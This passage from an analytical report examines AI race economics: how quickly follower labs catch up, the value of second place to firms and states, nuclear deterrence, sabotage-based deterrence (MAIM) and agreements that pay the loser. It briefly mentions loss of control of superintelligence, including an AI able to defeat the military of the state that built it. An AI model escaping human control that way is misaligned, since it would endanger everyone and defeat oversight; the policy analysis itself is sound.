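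Daily records of what each firm spends on each model would come much closer to measuring Anthropic's loss, and Ramp collects such records for some of its customers. A researcher could compare firms that tried Fable 5 between June 9 and June 12 with similar firms that stayed on Opus 4.8. If the first group moved spending to OpenAI during the suspension and back in July, Anthropic lost only sales. If that spending was still with OpenAI in October, Anthropic lost position too. The comparison would need some care, because firms that try a new model in its first three days are probably also quick to try a rival's.

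The order applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not check nationality, so it had to suspend Fable 5 for everyone for 19 days. This left no comparison group for measuring what the interruption cost. If American users had kept access, the difference between their later spending and that of other users would have been a fairly good measure.

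## How quickly followers catch up

A laboratory that loses customers during a delay may win some of them back if it soon matches its rivals again. It doesn't have to repeat all of their work. Its catch-up value is what it gains from arriving after the leader, whose work has made the laboratory's own work cheaper or faster.

Suppose a laboratory pauses for six months, then resumes with as many researchers and chips as its rival. If retracing the rival's progress takes as long as the original work did, the laboratory stays six months behind. If retracing takes half as long, the laboratory covers the missed six months of progress in three months, but the rival keeps advancing in that time, so the laboratory catches up about six months after it resumes. If retracing takes two-thirds as long, catching up takes a year.

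### How a leader's work helps its rivals

Published research lets later developers skip some of the failed experiments behind a result. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, save them more work because they can build on an existing model instead of training their own from scratch. Xu and colleagues cite a count of more than 150,000 published derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models alone.

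A follower can also train its model on a rival's outputs, which is usually called distillation. Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this with Claude. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that MiniMax could have collected about 100 billion tokens this way. DeepSeek needed only about 4 billion tokens to pass much of its R1 model's ability on to smaller models. On a test of graduate-level science, R1 scored 71.5 per cent. A distilled model with nearly the same number of active parameters scored 62.1 per cent, and a very small one scored 33.8 per cent.

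Researchers who change employers take knowledge with them, but they move between leaders and followers in both directions. Epoch AI notes that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for price differences, which helps the leaders attract and keep talent.

Computing costs fall for everyone, so developers that arrive late pay less than the early ones did. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the performance of the best models within a year.

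Just knowing that something can be done also helps followers. After Google DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team that knew only the outline of its design came fairly close to matching it within seven months. Several laboratories released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, the first such model, and some trained theirs with several times less computing power.

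Epoch AI doubts that copying the leader can make up for having a tenth of its computing power. Leaders copy followers too, particularly when the followers publish their models. Even a follower that understood a new model on the day of its release might need three months to train its own. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu use more computing power for experiments than for final training runs, so even with copying, they still have to find out what works. Epoch AI guesses that distillation makes a tenfold disadvantage several times smaller but doesn't eliminate it.

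A leading laboratory that pauses for safety is in a better position to catch up than much poorer followers. It keeps its chips and staff, so it needs the leader's work only to make up for lost time. The lags measured between leaders and those followers therefore probably overstate how long the laboratory would take to recover.

### Measured lags

The usual way to measure a follower's lag is to find how long ago a leading model first reached the follower's current score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) applies this method to a general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On December 3, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's own service. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi had been only 64 days behind when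 Moonshot published its weights on November 4. The other 29 days are the time between that release and December 3, so the lag depends partly on when in the release cycle it is measured.

Other groups use other tests. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's estimates of how long a task, measured by the time a person would need, a model can complete half the time. *How far behind are open models* compares 17 benchmarks, eight of them private, meaning that developers cannot see the questions. For cybersecurity, the UK government's AI Security Institute ran its own tests in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

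| Test | Source | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| General index, December 2026 | Raschka | 3 months |
| General index, January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months |
| Length of tasks, September 2026 | Mozilla | 4.4 months |
| Public benchmarks, 2026 | *How far behind are open models* | 4 to 6 months |
| Private benchmarks, 2026 | *How far behind are open models* | 8 to 10 months |
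| Cybersecurity, mid-2026 | AISI | 4 to 7 months |
| Cybersecurity, October 2026 | Epoch AI | 6 to 7 months |

AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June, matched a four-month-old Claude model on short tasks, but on long simulated attacks it only matched one that was nearly seven months old. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, also found that GLM-5.2 matched the four-month-old model in cybersecurity, but rated its overall ability equal to that of a six-month-old model. AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The October figure is at the upper end of AISI's later range, but it comes from a different test and a newer model, so it doesn't show that the lag has grown again.

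All these figures measure how long ago the leader had the follower's present ability. A leader deciding whether to pause needs to know how long the follower will take to match the leader's present ability, which may be longer. In July, the blogger scaling01 (2026) estimated in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that the Chinese frontier was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind by the first measure, but that Chinese developers would need about 11 months from April to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The AI Futures Project similarly estimated that China was four to eight months behind but would need about a year to catch up.

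The 11-month forecast may have been too long. Kimi K3.1 Pro passed Fable 5 on Raschka's index in November, and scaling01 had judged Fable 5 about as capable as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced seven months before Kimi's result. But scaling01 used Epoch AI's index and warned that Artificial Analysis' main index, which is closely related to Raschka's, gives heavy weight to the agent and coding tasks where Chinese models do best.

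The leading closed laboratories are much closer to one another. In Epoch AI's data, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 reached a score in November 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-5 had reached 109 days earlier. On the same day in February, Anthropic and OpenAI released models with nearly equal scores. Claude Opus 4.7, released in April, was 56 days behind a Google model. The lead switched between Google and OpenAI three times from December to March. The laboratories were usually only one to three points apart, and each score's error range is roughly ten points wide, so their order is uncertain.

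### What public scores miss

A developer may have a better model than any it has released. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) report in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that OpenAI held GPT-4 for 218 days between finishing training and releasing it. They estimate that about 114 days passed between the end of training for Mythos and the release of Fable 5. If a leader holds a model for 114 days and a follower holds its own for 30, a gap of 64 days between their releases means that the follower finished training 148 days after the leader. A leader that spends longer on safety tests therefore looks less far ahead than it is. Holding a model back also keeps rivals from training on its outputs.

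Benchmark scores also don't always reflect how useful a model is to customers. Developers can train for public tests, which may explain why open-weight models are further behind on private ones. *How far behind are open models* suggests that the lag may be even larger in real work, but also warns that outside companies hosting open-weight models sometimes run them badly, which would exaggerate the lag.

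The model with the higher test score is not always the more useful one. Claude Opus 4.5 scored slightly below the older GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index and below GPT-5.2 on tests by Cloutier and colleagues. Yet they write that most experts date the start of useful AI agents to Opus 4.5, because it was reliable and Anthropic had built better software around it. Kimi K3 outscored Fable 5 on their tests, but they still prefer Fable for daily work.

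Followers' models cost less to use. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI calculated that Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 at the developers' advertised prices. In a similar comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. A customer whose work needs only last winter's level of ability might reasonably choose the follower's model, although, as Menlo's figures showed, such customers bring in little revenue.

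### What a three-month lag costs

Suppose customers spend $100 million a month on a new generation of models for 18 months. The leader has the market to itself for the first three months. Then a follower releases an equally good model, and the two split sales equally. The leader earns $300 million alone and $750 million after that, so the first-place payoff, F, is $1.05 billion. The second-place payoff, S, is $750 million, and the payoff ratio, S/F, is 0.71. If a generation lasts T months and the follower arrives L months after the leader, the ratio is (T − L)/(T + L).

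Now suppose that, for each month it has the market to itself, the leader locks in a tenth of all customers for the rest of the generation. These customers might have signed contracts or, as in Xu and colleagues' model, learned to adapt one developer's model in ways that would not carry over to another. After three months, 30 per cent of customers are locked in. The follower gets half of the rest, or $525 million, and the leader gets $1.275 billion. The ratio falls to 0.41, and the payoff gap grows from $300 million to $750 million.

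| Follower's lag | Payoff ratio without lock-in | Payoff ratio with lock-in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| 3 months | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| 6 months | 0.50 | 0.15 |

Most evidence suggests that business customers switch easily, which favours the middle column. Catch-up value raises the ratio further. If the leader spent $400 million on development and the follower only $200 million, then without lock-in the leader is left with $650 million and the follower with $550 million, a ratio of 0.85. With lock-in, the same saving doesn't make up for the lost customers, and the ratio is 0.37.

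The next generation matters as much. Suppose both companies release their next models on the same day. The payoff ratio over both generations is 0.66 if the locked-in customers are free to switch again by then, and 0.47 if they stay with the leader.

Raschka dates Fable 5 to early June and Fable 5.1 to the start of September, and Fable 5.2 was leading by December 3. When the leader improves every three months, a follower three months behind never matches the leader's newest model. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, calls this "perpetual catch-up", because the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. The follower's income then depends on how much customers will pay for the previous generation.

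### Why leads might start to compound

So far, the follower's lag has stayed the same or shrunk. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND study published in February, Sytsma (2026) examines when a lead would instead grow by itself. Sytsma models two blocs of countries and tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and their computing hardware. Together with ordinary capital, these gaps determine the gap in income. The leader has a decisive economic advantage when the gaps reinforce one another so that the follower can no longer restore the balance within a useful time.

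One loop runs through use. Better AI leads to wider use, at a rate ρ, and wider use produces experience that improves the AI, at a rate β. Diffusion works against this loop, as the follower copies the leader's technology and adopts AI more widely. Let λx be the rate at which the quality gap would shrink by itself, and λz the same rate for the gap in use. If neither bloc is short of hardware, the lead compounds when

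βρ > λxλz.

Suppose both gaps would shrink by 20 per cent a year on their own, which makes the right side 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, the left side is 0.01 and the lead eventually halves about every seven years. If both are 0.3, the left side is 0.09 and the lead eventually doubles about every seven years. Sytsma calls the first case convergence and the second divergence. The size of the initial lead does not affect which one occurs.

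The other loop is reinvestment. When hardware is scarce, the richer bloc can build more of it, use AI more widely, learn more and become richer still. The parameter μ measures how strongly an income gap speeds up the growth of the hardware gap. Sytsma considers values from 0.003, close to present spending on cloud infrastructure as a share of world output, to 0.1, comparable to a wartime mobilisation. If the quality and hardware gaps again shrink by 20 per cent a year and capital moves fast, the formula implies that the lead compounds at a μ of 0.1 when β is above 0.2. At a μ of 0.003, β would have to exceed 13, far outside the range of 0 to 1 that Sytsma considers. By this calculation, reinvestment becomes dangerous only if spending rises far above today's level.

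Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. About a fifth converged, and half ended with the leader at least 100 times as rich as the follower within 20 years. Every value in a range was equally likely to be drawn, whether or not it was plausible, so these shares are not estimates of how likely each outcome is.

The result depends largely on the range of values used for how effectively AI improves itself. In five-eighths of that range, self-improvement is strong enough to widen the quality gap without any help from use or reinvestment, which always causes divergence in the model. Self-improvement this strong was present in 96 per cent of the runs that reached the 100-fold gap. Of the roughly 1,500 runs without it, more than half converged and only 82, about 5 per cent, reached that gap.

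A longer head start made extreme outcomes more common but barely changed the share of runs that converged. With fast-moving capital, 46 per cent of runs reached the 100-fold gap after a three-month head start and 62 per cent after a two-year one. If the same applies to laboratories, the length of a safety delay would have little effect on whether leads compound, but it would affect how far behind the delayed laboratory ends up if they do.

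The model describes blocs of countries in which AI can replace all human labour, so it applies only loosely to companies. Laboratories in the same city hire one another's staff and use the same cloud providers, which should speed up diffusion. Sytsma also notes that if followers caught up faster as the gap widened, the gap would grow very large but not without limit.

### AI research done by AI

Sytsma bases the most extreme value for self-improvement on the current pace of AI software, which doubles in efficiency about every six months. Sytsma then assumes that AI researchers make progress four times as fast, that half of this progress matters for quality, and that a quarter of the leader's extra progress does not leak to the follower. The quality gap would then double about every 17 months. If only a twentieth stayed with the leader, doubling would take more than six years. The speed of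 divergence therefore depends heavily on the share that stays with the leader, which nobody has measured. Sytsma chose a quarter for simplicity.

If research sped up, a follower the same number of months behind would be missing more progress. At four times the present pace, a follower three months behind would be missing as much progress as the field now makes in a year. Tan's view that second place is worth almost nothing could therefore come true even if the follower didn't slow down.

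Unequal computing power would add to this, since a company with more chips can run more AI systems to do research. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. In April, Epoch AI judged AI's help with research to be noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected that to change within a few years. Anthropic argues that Chinese laboratories have world-class talent and that computing power limits them. Anthropic competes with these laboratories, but Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu, has also said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

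The effect of learning from use may also be growing. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that closed laboratories will pull ahead in one area, possibly by training their models directly on user feedback. Developers that only publish weights see little of this feedback because other companies run their models.

These arguments apply more to Chinese and open-weight developers than to the race between Anthropic and OpenAI, both of which have enormous computing power and many customers. OpenAI had three times Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 and lost that lead within a year. That reversal would have been unlikely if use and reinvestment had been strong enough to make leads compound.

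### What would show a change of regime

If leads were starting to compound, followers would take longer to match each new leading model than they took to match the one before. The evidence conflicts. Cloutier and colleagues find that the time to catch up roughly halves with each era of AI. Open-weight models needed 8.5 months to match the first reasoning model, and five to six months to match the first models of the agent era. *How far behind are open models* finds that the lag has grown since January 2025. Cloutier and colleagues compare only three eras, and they time only how long followers take to match the first leading models of each, so their result is weak evidence of how far ahead the leaders have moved since.

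Mozilla's figures suggest that open-weight models are catching up with closed ones. The length of task that open-weight models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. Closed models can currently complete tasks 1.74 times as long. If both rates continued, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months, though small errors in either rate would change that projection considerably.

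A constant lag is ambiguous. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by less than four. Diffusion could be reducing the lead while the leader's greater computing power restores it. In that case, the lag should shrink if the follower gets more chips. If the lag grew even as the difference in computing power narrowed, that would be much stronger evidence of divergence.

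A fair test of how quickly followers catch up would use private benchmarks and count from the day each developer finished training, which only the developers know. If leading models appear every three months and followers need another three to nine months to match them, five comparisons would take well over a year. Sytsma therefore recommends also tracking the causes of the gap, which are how fast AI use spreads, how much each side invests in hardware, and how much models improve through use. In the simulations, a follower that acted while the gap was small gained much more than one that waited, and intervention generally did little once self-improvement was driving the gap.

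## What second place is worth in security

A company that falls too far behind to catch up may have to close or sell itself to a competitor, while a state could lose its independence. For states, the second-place payoff, S, therefore includes survival as well as income. People who want the United States to race for superintelligence usually assume that S is near zero or negative.

The argument that a state would lose its security by coming second assumes that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive advantage, that it could use that advantage before its rival caught up, that it would choose to do so, and that the rival couldn't prevent it. If any of these premises is false, the second state may keep its security.

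Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, adopt the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of a decisive advantage as superiority great enough for "complete world domination". Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, use a military version and name two conditions for it. Superintelligence would have to bring a sudden leap in military power, because rivals could keep up with gradual improvement. It would also have to undermine nuclear deterrence, the threat of retaliation that now protects nuclear powers from invasion. Katzke and Futerman assume both conditions to test the case for racing on its own terms, but they don't argue that either will hold.

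### Whether superintelligence would defeat nuclear deterrence

The boldest claim is from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who predicts that older militaries would be hopelessly outclassed within years and that the military advantage would be decisive even against nuclear weapons (quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025). Rendall and colleagues describe two ways AI might overcome a nuclear deterrent. It might find and destroy an enemy's missile submarines and mobile launchers before they could fire, or it might make possible a missile defence that stops every missile.

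The political scientist James Fearon gives the main objection in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. He argues that to deter an attack, a nuclear power needs only a reasonable chance of destroying some of the attacker's cities. North Korea has 7 per cent of America's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. If an enormous advantage in wealth and conventional forces doesn't let the United States overthrow the North Korean government, an advantage in AI may not let it overthrow China's.

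A disarming attack would have to succeed almost perfectly at the first attempt, without a realistic test. If a defender has 100 nuclear weapons in separate places, and the attacker has an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying them all is only 37 per cent. At 99.9 per cent per weapon, it is 90 per cent, which still leaves the attacker a one-in-ten chance of losing at least one city. The chances may not be independent, because a flaw in the command system might disable every weapon at once. Fearon therefore recommends cutting such systems off from outside networks more rigorously. He adds that such damage would probably be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government.

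The defender can also respond without advanced AI, by building decoys, putting submarines in large lakes, or hiding bombs in the attacker's own country, where missile defences would be useless.

Fearon accepts that AI could help a state take territory from a country without nuclear weapons, or territory that a nuclear power does not consider vital. He compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, which the side willing to risk nuclear war more wins. A nuclear power that came second in AI could therefore probably protect its capital, but it might lose a contest over something its rival cared about more.

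Rendall and colleagues are less confident that anyone can predict the limits of superintelligence. They suggest that people speculating about whether it could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon answers that if we assume AI could do anything the laws of physics permit, we can imagine endless threats but can't plan for any of them. That is sensible for planning, but it doesn't show that a disarming attack is impossible. His case is strongest when AI improves familiar weapons and weakest when AI could manipulate the people who control them, a possibility he admits he has no answer to.

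### Whether a lead would last long enough to use

The case for a usable lead depends on AI speeding up research, including research on AI. Rendall and colleagues cite a forecast by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse that, if nobody agrees to slow down, a century's worth of technological progress is likely to happen in a decade. At that pace, a state eight months behind would lag by nearly seven years of progress at the ordinary rate.

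Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that a decisive advantage may require a very large lead. If AI progress is divided into numbered levels, a state at level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. On this view, reaching a particular level first doesn't win the race, so a follower has to stay close to the leader but doesn't have to arrive first.

Designs also have to be turned into weapons. Fearon points out that a brilliant plan for a drone swarm still needs factories, trained operators and thousands of small decisions. Suppose two states each need three years to turn a new design into a working force, and one gets the design eight months after the other. The leader has the new force to itself for eight months. That might be long enough to seize disputed territory, but it is a short time to permanently subdue a nuclear power. The lead would be longer if the leader's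 AI also made its factories much faster.

A follower can narrow the gap by stealing the leader's model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies generally reach level two or three on a five-level security scale, where only level five can stop a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. They judge that companies could not reach level four or five within a few months. Katzke and Futerman note that stricter security would probably also concentrate the project in fewer places, where a single military attack could do more damage.

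In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, RAND analyst Mazarr doubts that a state will take the lead in everything at one moment. He expects thousands of small steps and uneven progress, with some military and economic applications arriving years before others. If he is right, a state could be second in some fields and first in others.

A sudden leap in AI would make second place much worse, but it would also make first place less attractive. Katzke and Futerman argue that the faster AI improves, the less time its builders have to develop ways to control it. An AI able to defeat every foreign military could also defeat the military of the state that built it. People who think S is very low because progress will be explosive should therefore think the winner is less likely to receive F.

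### Whether the winner would use its advantage

A government can't be sure what a dominant rival would do, and the rival may change its mind or its leaders. Katzke and Futerman describe a common assumption in international relations theory that states regard being at an adversary's mercy as the worst possible outcome. Under this assumption, S is low even if the winner never attacks. American statements give rivals some reason to worry. In a 2024 essay, Amodei called for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", and hoped for an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

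Katzke and Futerman use an example to show what the assumption implies. Suppose the United States has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one. If it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China builds one and either loses control of it or gains a decisive advantage. If the United States thinks Chinese dominance is as bad as human extinction, it should build, because a 10 per cent risk is lower than a 20 per cent risk.

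The result changes if dominance is much less bad than extinction. Suppose China would also have a 10 per cent chance of losing control. Holding back then carries a 2 per cent chance of extinction and an 18 per cent chance of Chinese dominance. If we count only these losses, the United States should hold back if it considers dominance less than 44 per cent as bad as extinction. Most countries have no nuclear weapons and could not defeat an invasion by a great power, and few would call their position nearly as bad as extinction.

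The winner would also have reasons to use its power with restraint. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that a state with well-controlled AI would still face misuse by its own citizens, gradual loss of human control, and war with desperate rivals. A winner might also sell or share what it built, which is why Abraham and colleagues give the second country a positive payoff. But a follower can't rely on restraint or sharing, and it may have to decide how fast to work years before it learns what the winner intends.

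### Whether the rival could stop it

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in 2025 that states would act to stop a rival from pulling ahead. In the passages that Mazarr quotes, they propose a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Each great power would threaten to sabotage any rival project that seemed likely to give its owner a monopoly on superintelligence. The sabotage could escalate from covert interference in training runs to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Delaney notes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that the targets could include the power supply as well as data centres.

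If the threat of sabotage worked, no state would try for a decisive advantage, because it would expect to lose its project before it succeeded. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that stability requires each side to be able to see what the other is doing and to have the means to sabotage it.

Mazarr doubts that either side meets this condition. He argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets on the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's AI would rarely be good enough to justify a war, and there is no obvious point to attack. A state that reached superintelligence before the attack came might also be able to block it. The threat could therefore fail to slow anyone down while leaving both sides constantly afraid of a strike.

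Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country starting a war with a nuclear power over apparently harmless research. But they think a government might take the risk if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself, and they point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which the runners-up regularly attacked the leader. They conclude that if spies can steal an American project's results, China keeps pace, and if they can't, China has more reason to attack.

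Sabotage narrows the payoff gap by lowering the expected value of first place, because a state that pulls ahead may lose its data centres or find itself at war. A deterrent force that can survive an attack and retaliate narrows the gap by raising the value of second place. Mazarr makes a similar distinction when he says that MAIM inverts the logic of the Cold War. MAIM depends on both sides being ready to strike first, whereas nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to do so successfully.

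Second place is disastrous only if all four premises hold, so small differences in confidence about each one can greatly change the expected value of S. Suppose S is −100 if all four are true and 50 otherwise. If a government gives each premise a 70 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, the chance that all four are true is 24 per cent and expected S is 14. If it gives each premise 90 per cent, the combined chance is 66 per cent and expected S is −48. Two governments could therefore agree that every premise is probably true and still disagree about whether expected S is positive.

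### Making second place survivable

RAND's AGI Rideout strategy aims to keep the United States secure whatever course the race takes. It calls for making the American AI industry harder to cripple and developing ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces as they change. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, say that it is neither a plan for winning the race nor a limit on the speed of AI development.

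The name "Rideout" comes from nuclear strategy, in which a force "rides out" an attack if enough of it survives to retaliate. During the Cold War, both superpowers put missiles in submarines and hardened silos for this purpose. An enemy then gained little by striking first, and the defender did not have to fire at the first warning. Rideout applies the same reasoning to AI. If a state can absorb an attack on its data centres and withstand a rival's new weapons, it has less reason to panic when the rival moves ahead.

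In an essay for the 2025 collection, Mueller describes what such protection involves. The possible targets include laboratories, chip factories, data centres, power lines, AI models and the people who build them. A government can hide, harden or actively defend these targets, and keep spare capacity so that no single loss stops the system. Mazarr would also protect the rest of society by better securing critical infrastructure and preparing to keep essential services running during an attack.

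Mueller does not estimate the cost of defence, but he explains why it could be high. A state pays for most defences in advance, whether or not an attack comes. Duplicate facilities and strict security also slow research down. Partial protection may be worth little, because an attacker can choose the weakest point. Private companies own most of the American AI industry and may resist the expense and delay. However, the industry's size and variety already make it difficult to cripple. Threatening retaliation would be cheaper because the United States already pays for the necessary forces, but it works poorly against sabotage that nobody can trace.

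Suppose, for example, that F is 100 and resilience raises S from −50 to 20. A state level with its rival gains 35 in expected payoff, half of the improvement in S. With the contest sensitivity of 0.075 used earlier, a state that plans a six-month safety delay gains about 43, because the delay makes it more likely to finish second. Resilience also cuts the loss of position caused by the delay from 16.6 to 8.9. A government that intends to go slowly therefore has more reason to pay for resilience than one that intends to race.

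If China believes that sabotage is its only defence against an American monopoly, hardening American data centres raises S for the United States and lowers it for China. Mueller notes that a state can't maximise both its own protection and the vulnerability that might reassure its rival. Measures that help people survive an attack, such as backup power for hospitals, don't create this trade-off, and neither do more secure nuclear forces if both sides have them.

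In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that resilience should be central to both competitive and defensive AI strategy. Supporters of resilience still consider some lags harmful. Mazarr's plan includes enough investment in AI to avoid falling decisively behind, so it could make a short delay tolerable but wouldn't justify an indefinite one.

### The Soviet atomic bomb

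The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945 and had a monopoly on the weapon until the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. In those four years, the United States did not conquer the Soviet Union or stop it from building a bomb, and the monopoly did not prevent Stalin from blockading West Berlin in 1948. Some Americans called for a preventive war, but President Truman rejected the idea.

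Second place was therefore worth far more than zero, though the Soviet Union did not become secure in 1949. It had few bombs at first, and until the mid-1950s it lacked bombers that could reach American cities and return. Until then it relied largely on its army, which could have overrun much of western Europe. The delay before it could reliably retaliate against the United States was closer to ten years than four.

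Several parts of this history probably apply to AI. Soviet spies obtained key information from the Manhattan Project, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect similar theft of AI models. The United States also needed time to turn its invention into a usable force, and had only about fifty atomic bombs in 1948. China already has nuclear weapons, an advantage the Soviet Union lacked in 1945. Tan contrasts the AGI race with the nuclear standoff because a loser in AI has no second strike, but this follows from Tan's assumption that AGI brings domination in every field. If Fearon is right, the loser would keep the nuclear second strike it has now.

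A country with a small nuclear arsenal can deter one with a much larger arsenal because a few bombs can destroy several cities. Nobody knows whether an older AI system gives similar protection against a newer one. If defending a computer network requires AI as good as the attacker's, a follower with a powerful system could still be defenceless.

The bomb also did little to speed up the invention of better bombs, so the Soviet lag did not grow by itself, as a lag in AI might. The supply of material from reactors and enrichment plants limited how fast the United States could make bombs, but Rendall and colleagues note that AI systems could copy themselves in large numbers. They add that AI is harder to count than aircraft or missiles. American aircraft detected fallout from the first Soviet test within days, but a state might not know that a rival had caught up with it in AI or pulled ahead.

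The history of the atomic bomb is good evidence that a temporary monopoly need not lead to conquest, but much weaker evidence that a follower in AI could become secure by building what the leader had built four years earlier.

### When a state refuses a delay that a company would accept

A negative S makes the payoff gap larger than F, but a state's willingness to delay also depends on how it values a catastrophe, as shown earlier. Suppose two evenly matched racers each face a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe, and a six-month delay by one of them cuts this to 10 per cent for both. First place is worth 100, and κ is again 0.075. The table values catastrophe at zero for the company, because it can lose only what it has, and at −100 or −200 for the states.

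| Racer | S | Value of catastrophe | Expected payoff without the delay | Expected payoff with the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company with a good second place | 60 | 0 | 64 | 68 |
| State that expects defeat to be harmful | −50 | −100 | 0 | −2 |
| State with the same view of defeat but a greater fear of catastrophe | −50 | −200 | −20 | −12 |
| State that thinks defeat is as bad as catastrophe | −200 | −200 | −80 | −95 |
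| State with a secure deterrent | 20 | −200 | 8 | 26 |

The company accepts the delay. The delay is also clearly worthwhile for a state with a secure deterrent. The state in the second row refuses it, even though it thinks a catastrophe would be twice as bad as defeat, and would accept only if it valued catastrophe at −124 or lower. Under the assumption in Katzke and Futerman's example, the state in the fourth row cares only about its chance of winning safely. It also refuses, because the delay lowers that chance from 40 to 35 per cent.

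When S is low, a state also needs more trust in its rivals before it will hold back. Katzke and Futerman illustrate the race with payoffs of 10 for joint restraint, 2 for building alone, 1 if both race and 0 for holding back alone. (Their printed table swaps the 2 and the 0, but their text requires this order.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 11 per cent likely to do the same. They infer that verification could be far from perfect. But if superintelligence is decisive, being left behind might be worth −20 and an even race −10. The state would then need to be about 56 per cent sure that its rival will hold back.

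Delay has a security benefit that these figures leave out. A state that visibly slows down gives its rival less reason to launch a preventive attack, and war could destroy the value of both first and second place. But Sarah Kreps argues in the RAND collection that the greatest danger lies in a long period when governments are unsure of each other's capabilities, and a delay might prolong it. In the same collection, Miles Brundage considers speed more dangerous because it encourages both sides to neglect safety and security.

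Some governments may not fear second place as much as the argument for racing implies. Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders might be content to let America reach AGI first, expecting to copy it and put it to better use. For them, S could be close to F or even higher.

Officials' beliefs about S can matter as much as its true value. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a RAND exercise in which participants advised the president on a Chinese programme to build AGI within 12 months. Those who thought AGI would give the first mover an advantage favoured a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with China. The crisis was imaginary, so the exercise is only a rough guide to what a real government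 would do. Mueller advises the leading state not to exaggerate what AGI could do for its military, but he notes that AI companies seeking investment have strong reasons to exaggerate.

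## Agreements that raise the payoff to second place

RAND's Rideout strategy would let a state make second place safer on its own. Rivals could also agree, before anyone wins, on what the loser will get. In 1983 the economist Marion Stewart studied research races in which a share parameter sets how the winner and the losers split the profits from a discovery. Stewart found that the split that maximises the industry's combined profit always gives the losers something.

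Each company ignores how its own effort affects its rival. Extra effort makes a company more likely to win today, and if it wins, its rival receives the second-place payoff, S, instead of staying in an undecided race worth V to it. If S is below V, a win harms the rival, and both companies work harder than is best for their combined profit. They work too little if S is above V, as in Doraszelski's model. Combined profit is highest when S equals V. Companies enter a race only if V is positive, so the best S is positive too.

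Suppose two companies compete for a discovery that will bring 100 in profit. A company that wants a success rate of h per year must spend 50h² a year, and both companies discount the future at 10 per cent a year.

| Winner's and loser's shares | Value of the race to each company | Average time to discovery |
|---|---|---|
| 100 and 0 | 30.4 | 9 months |
| 63.5 and 36.5 | 36.5 | 22 months |
| 50 and 50 | 34.8 | 39 months |

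The companies do best when the loser gets a little over half as much as the winner. They gain by spending less on research, while customers wait more than a year longer for the discovery. Competition authorities have good reason to be suspicious of such agreements.

In a dangerous race, laboratories can also gain more from the extra time than they lose by waiting. In Gan's model with three laboratories, the winner receives 100 and each loser 25, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent. If the winner had to give 12.5 to each of the others, the payoffs would be 75 and 37.5, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 49 per cent. Before discounting, each laboratory's expected payoff would rise from 12.5 to about 26, because the chance of avoiding catastrophe would roughly double. An equal split would halve the winner's payoff from 100 to 50 and lower the chance of catastrophe to 12 per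 cent.

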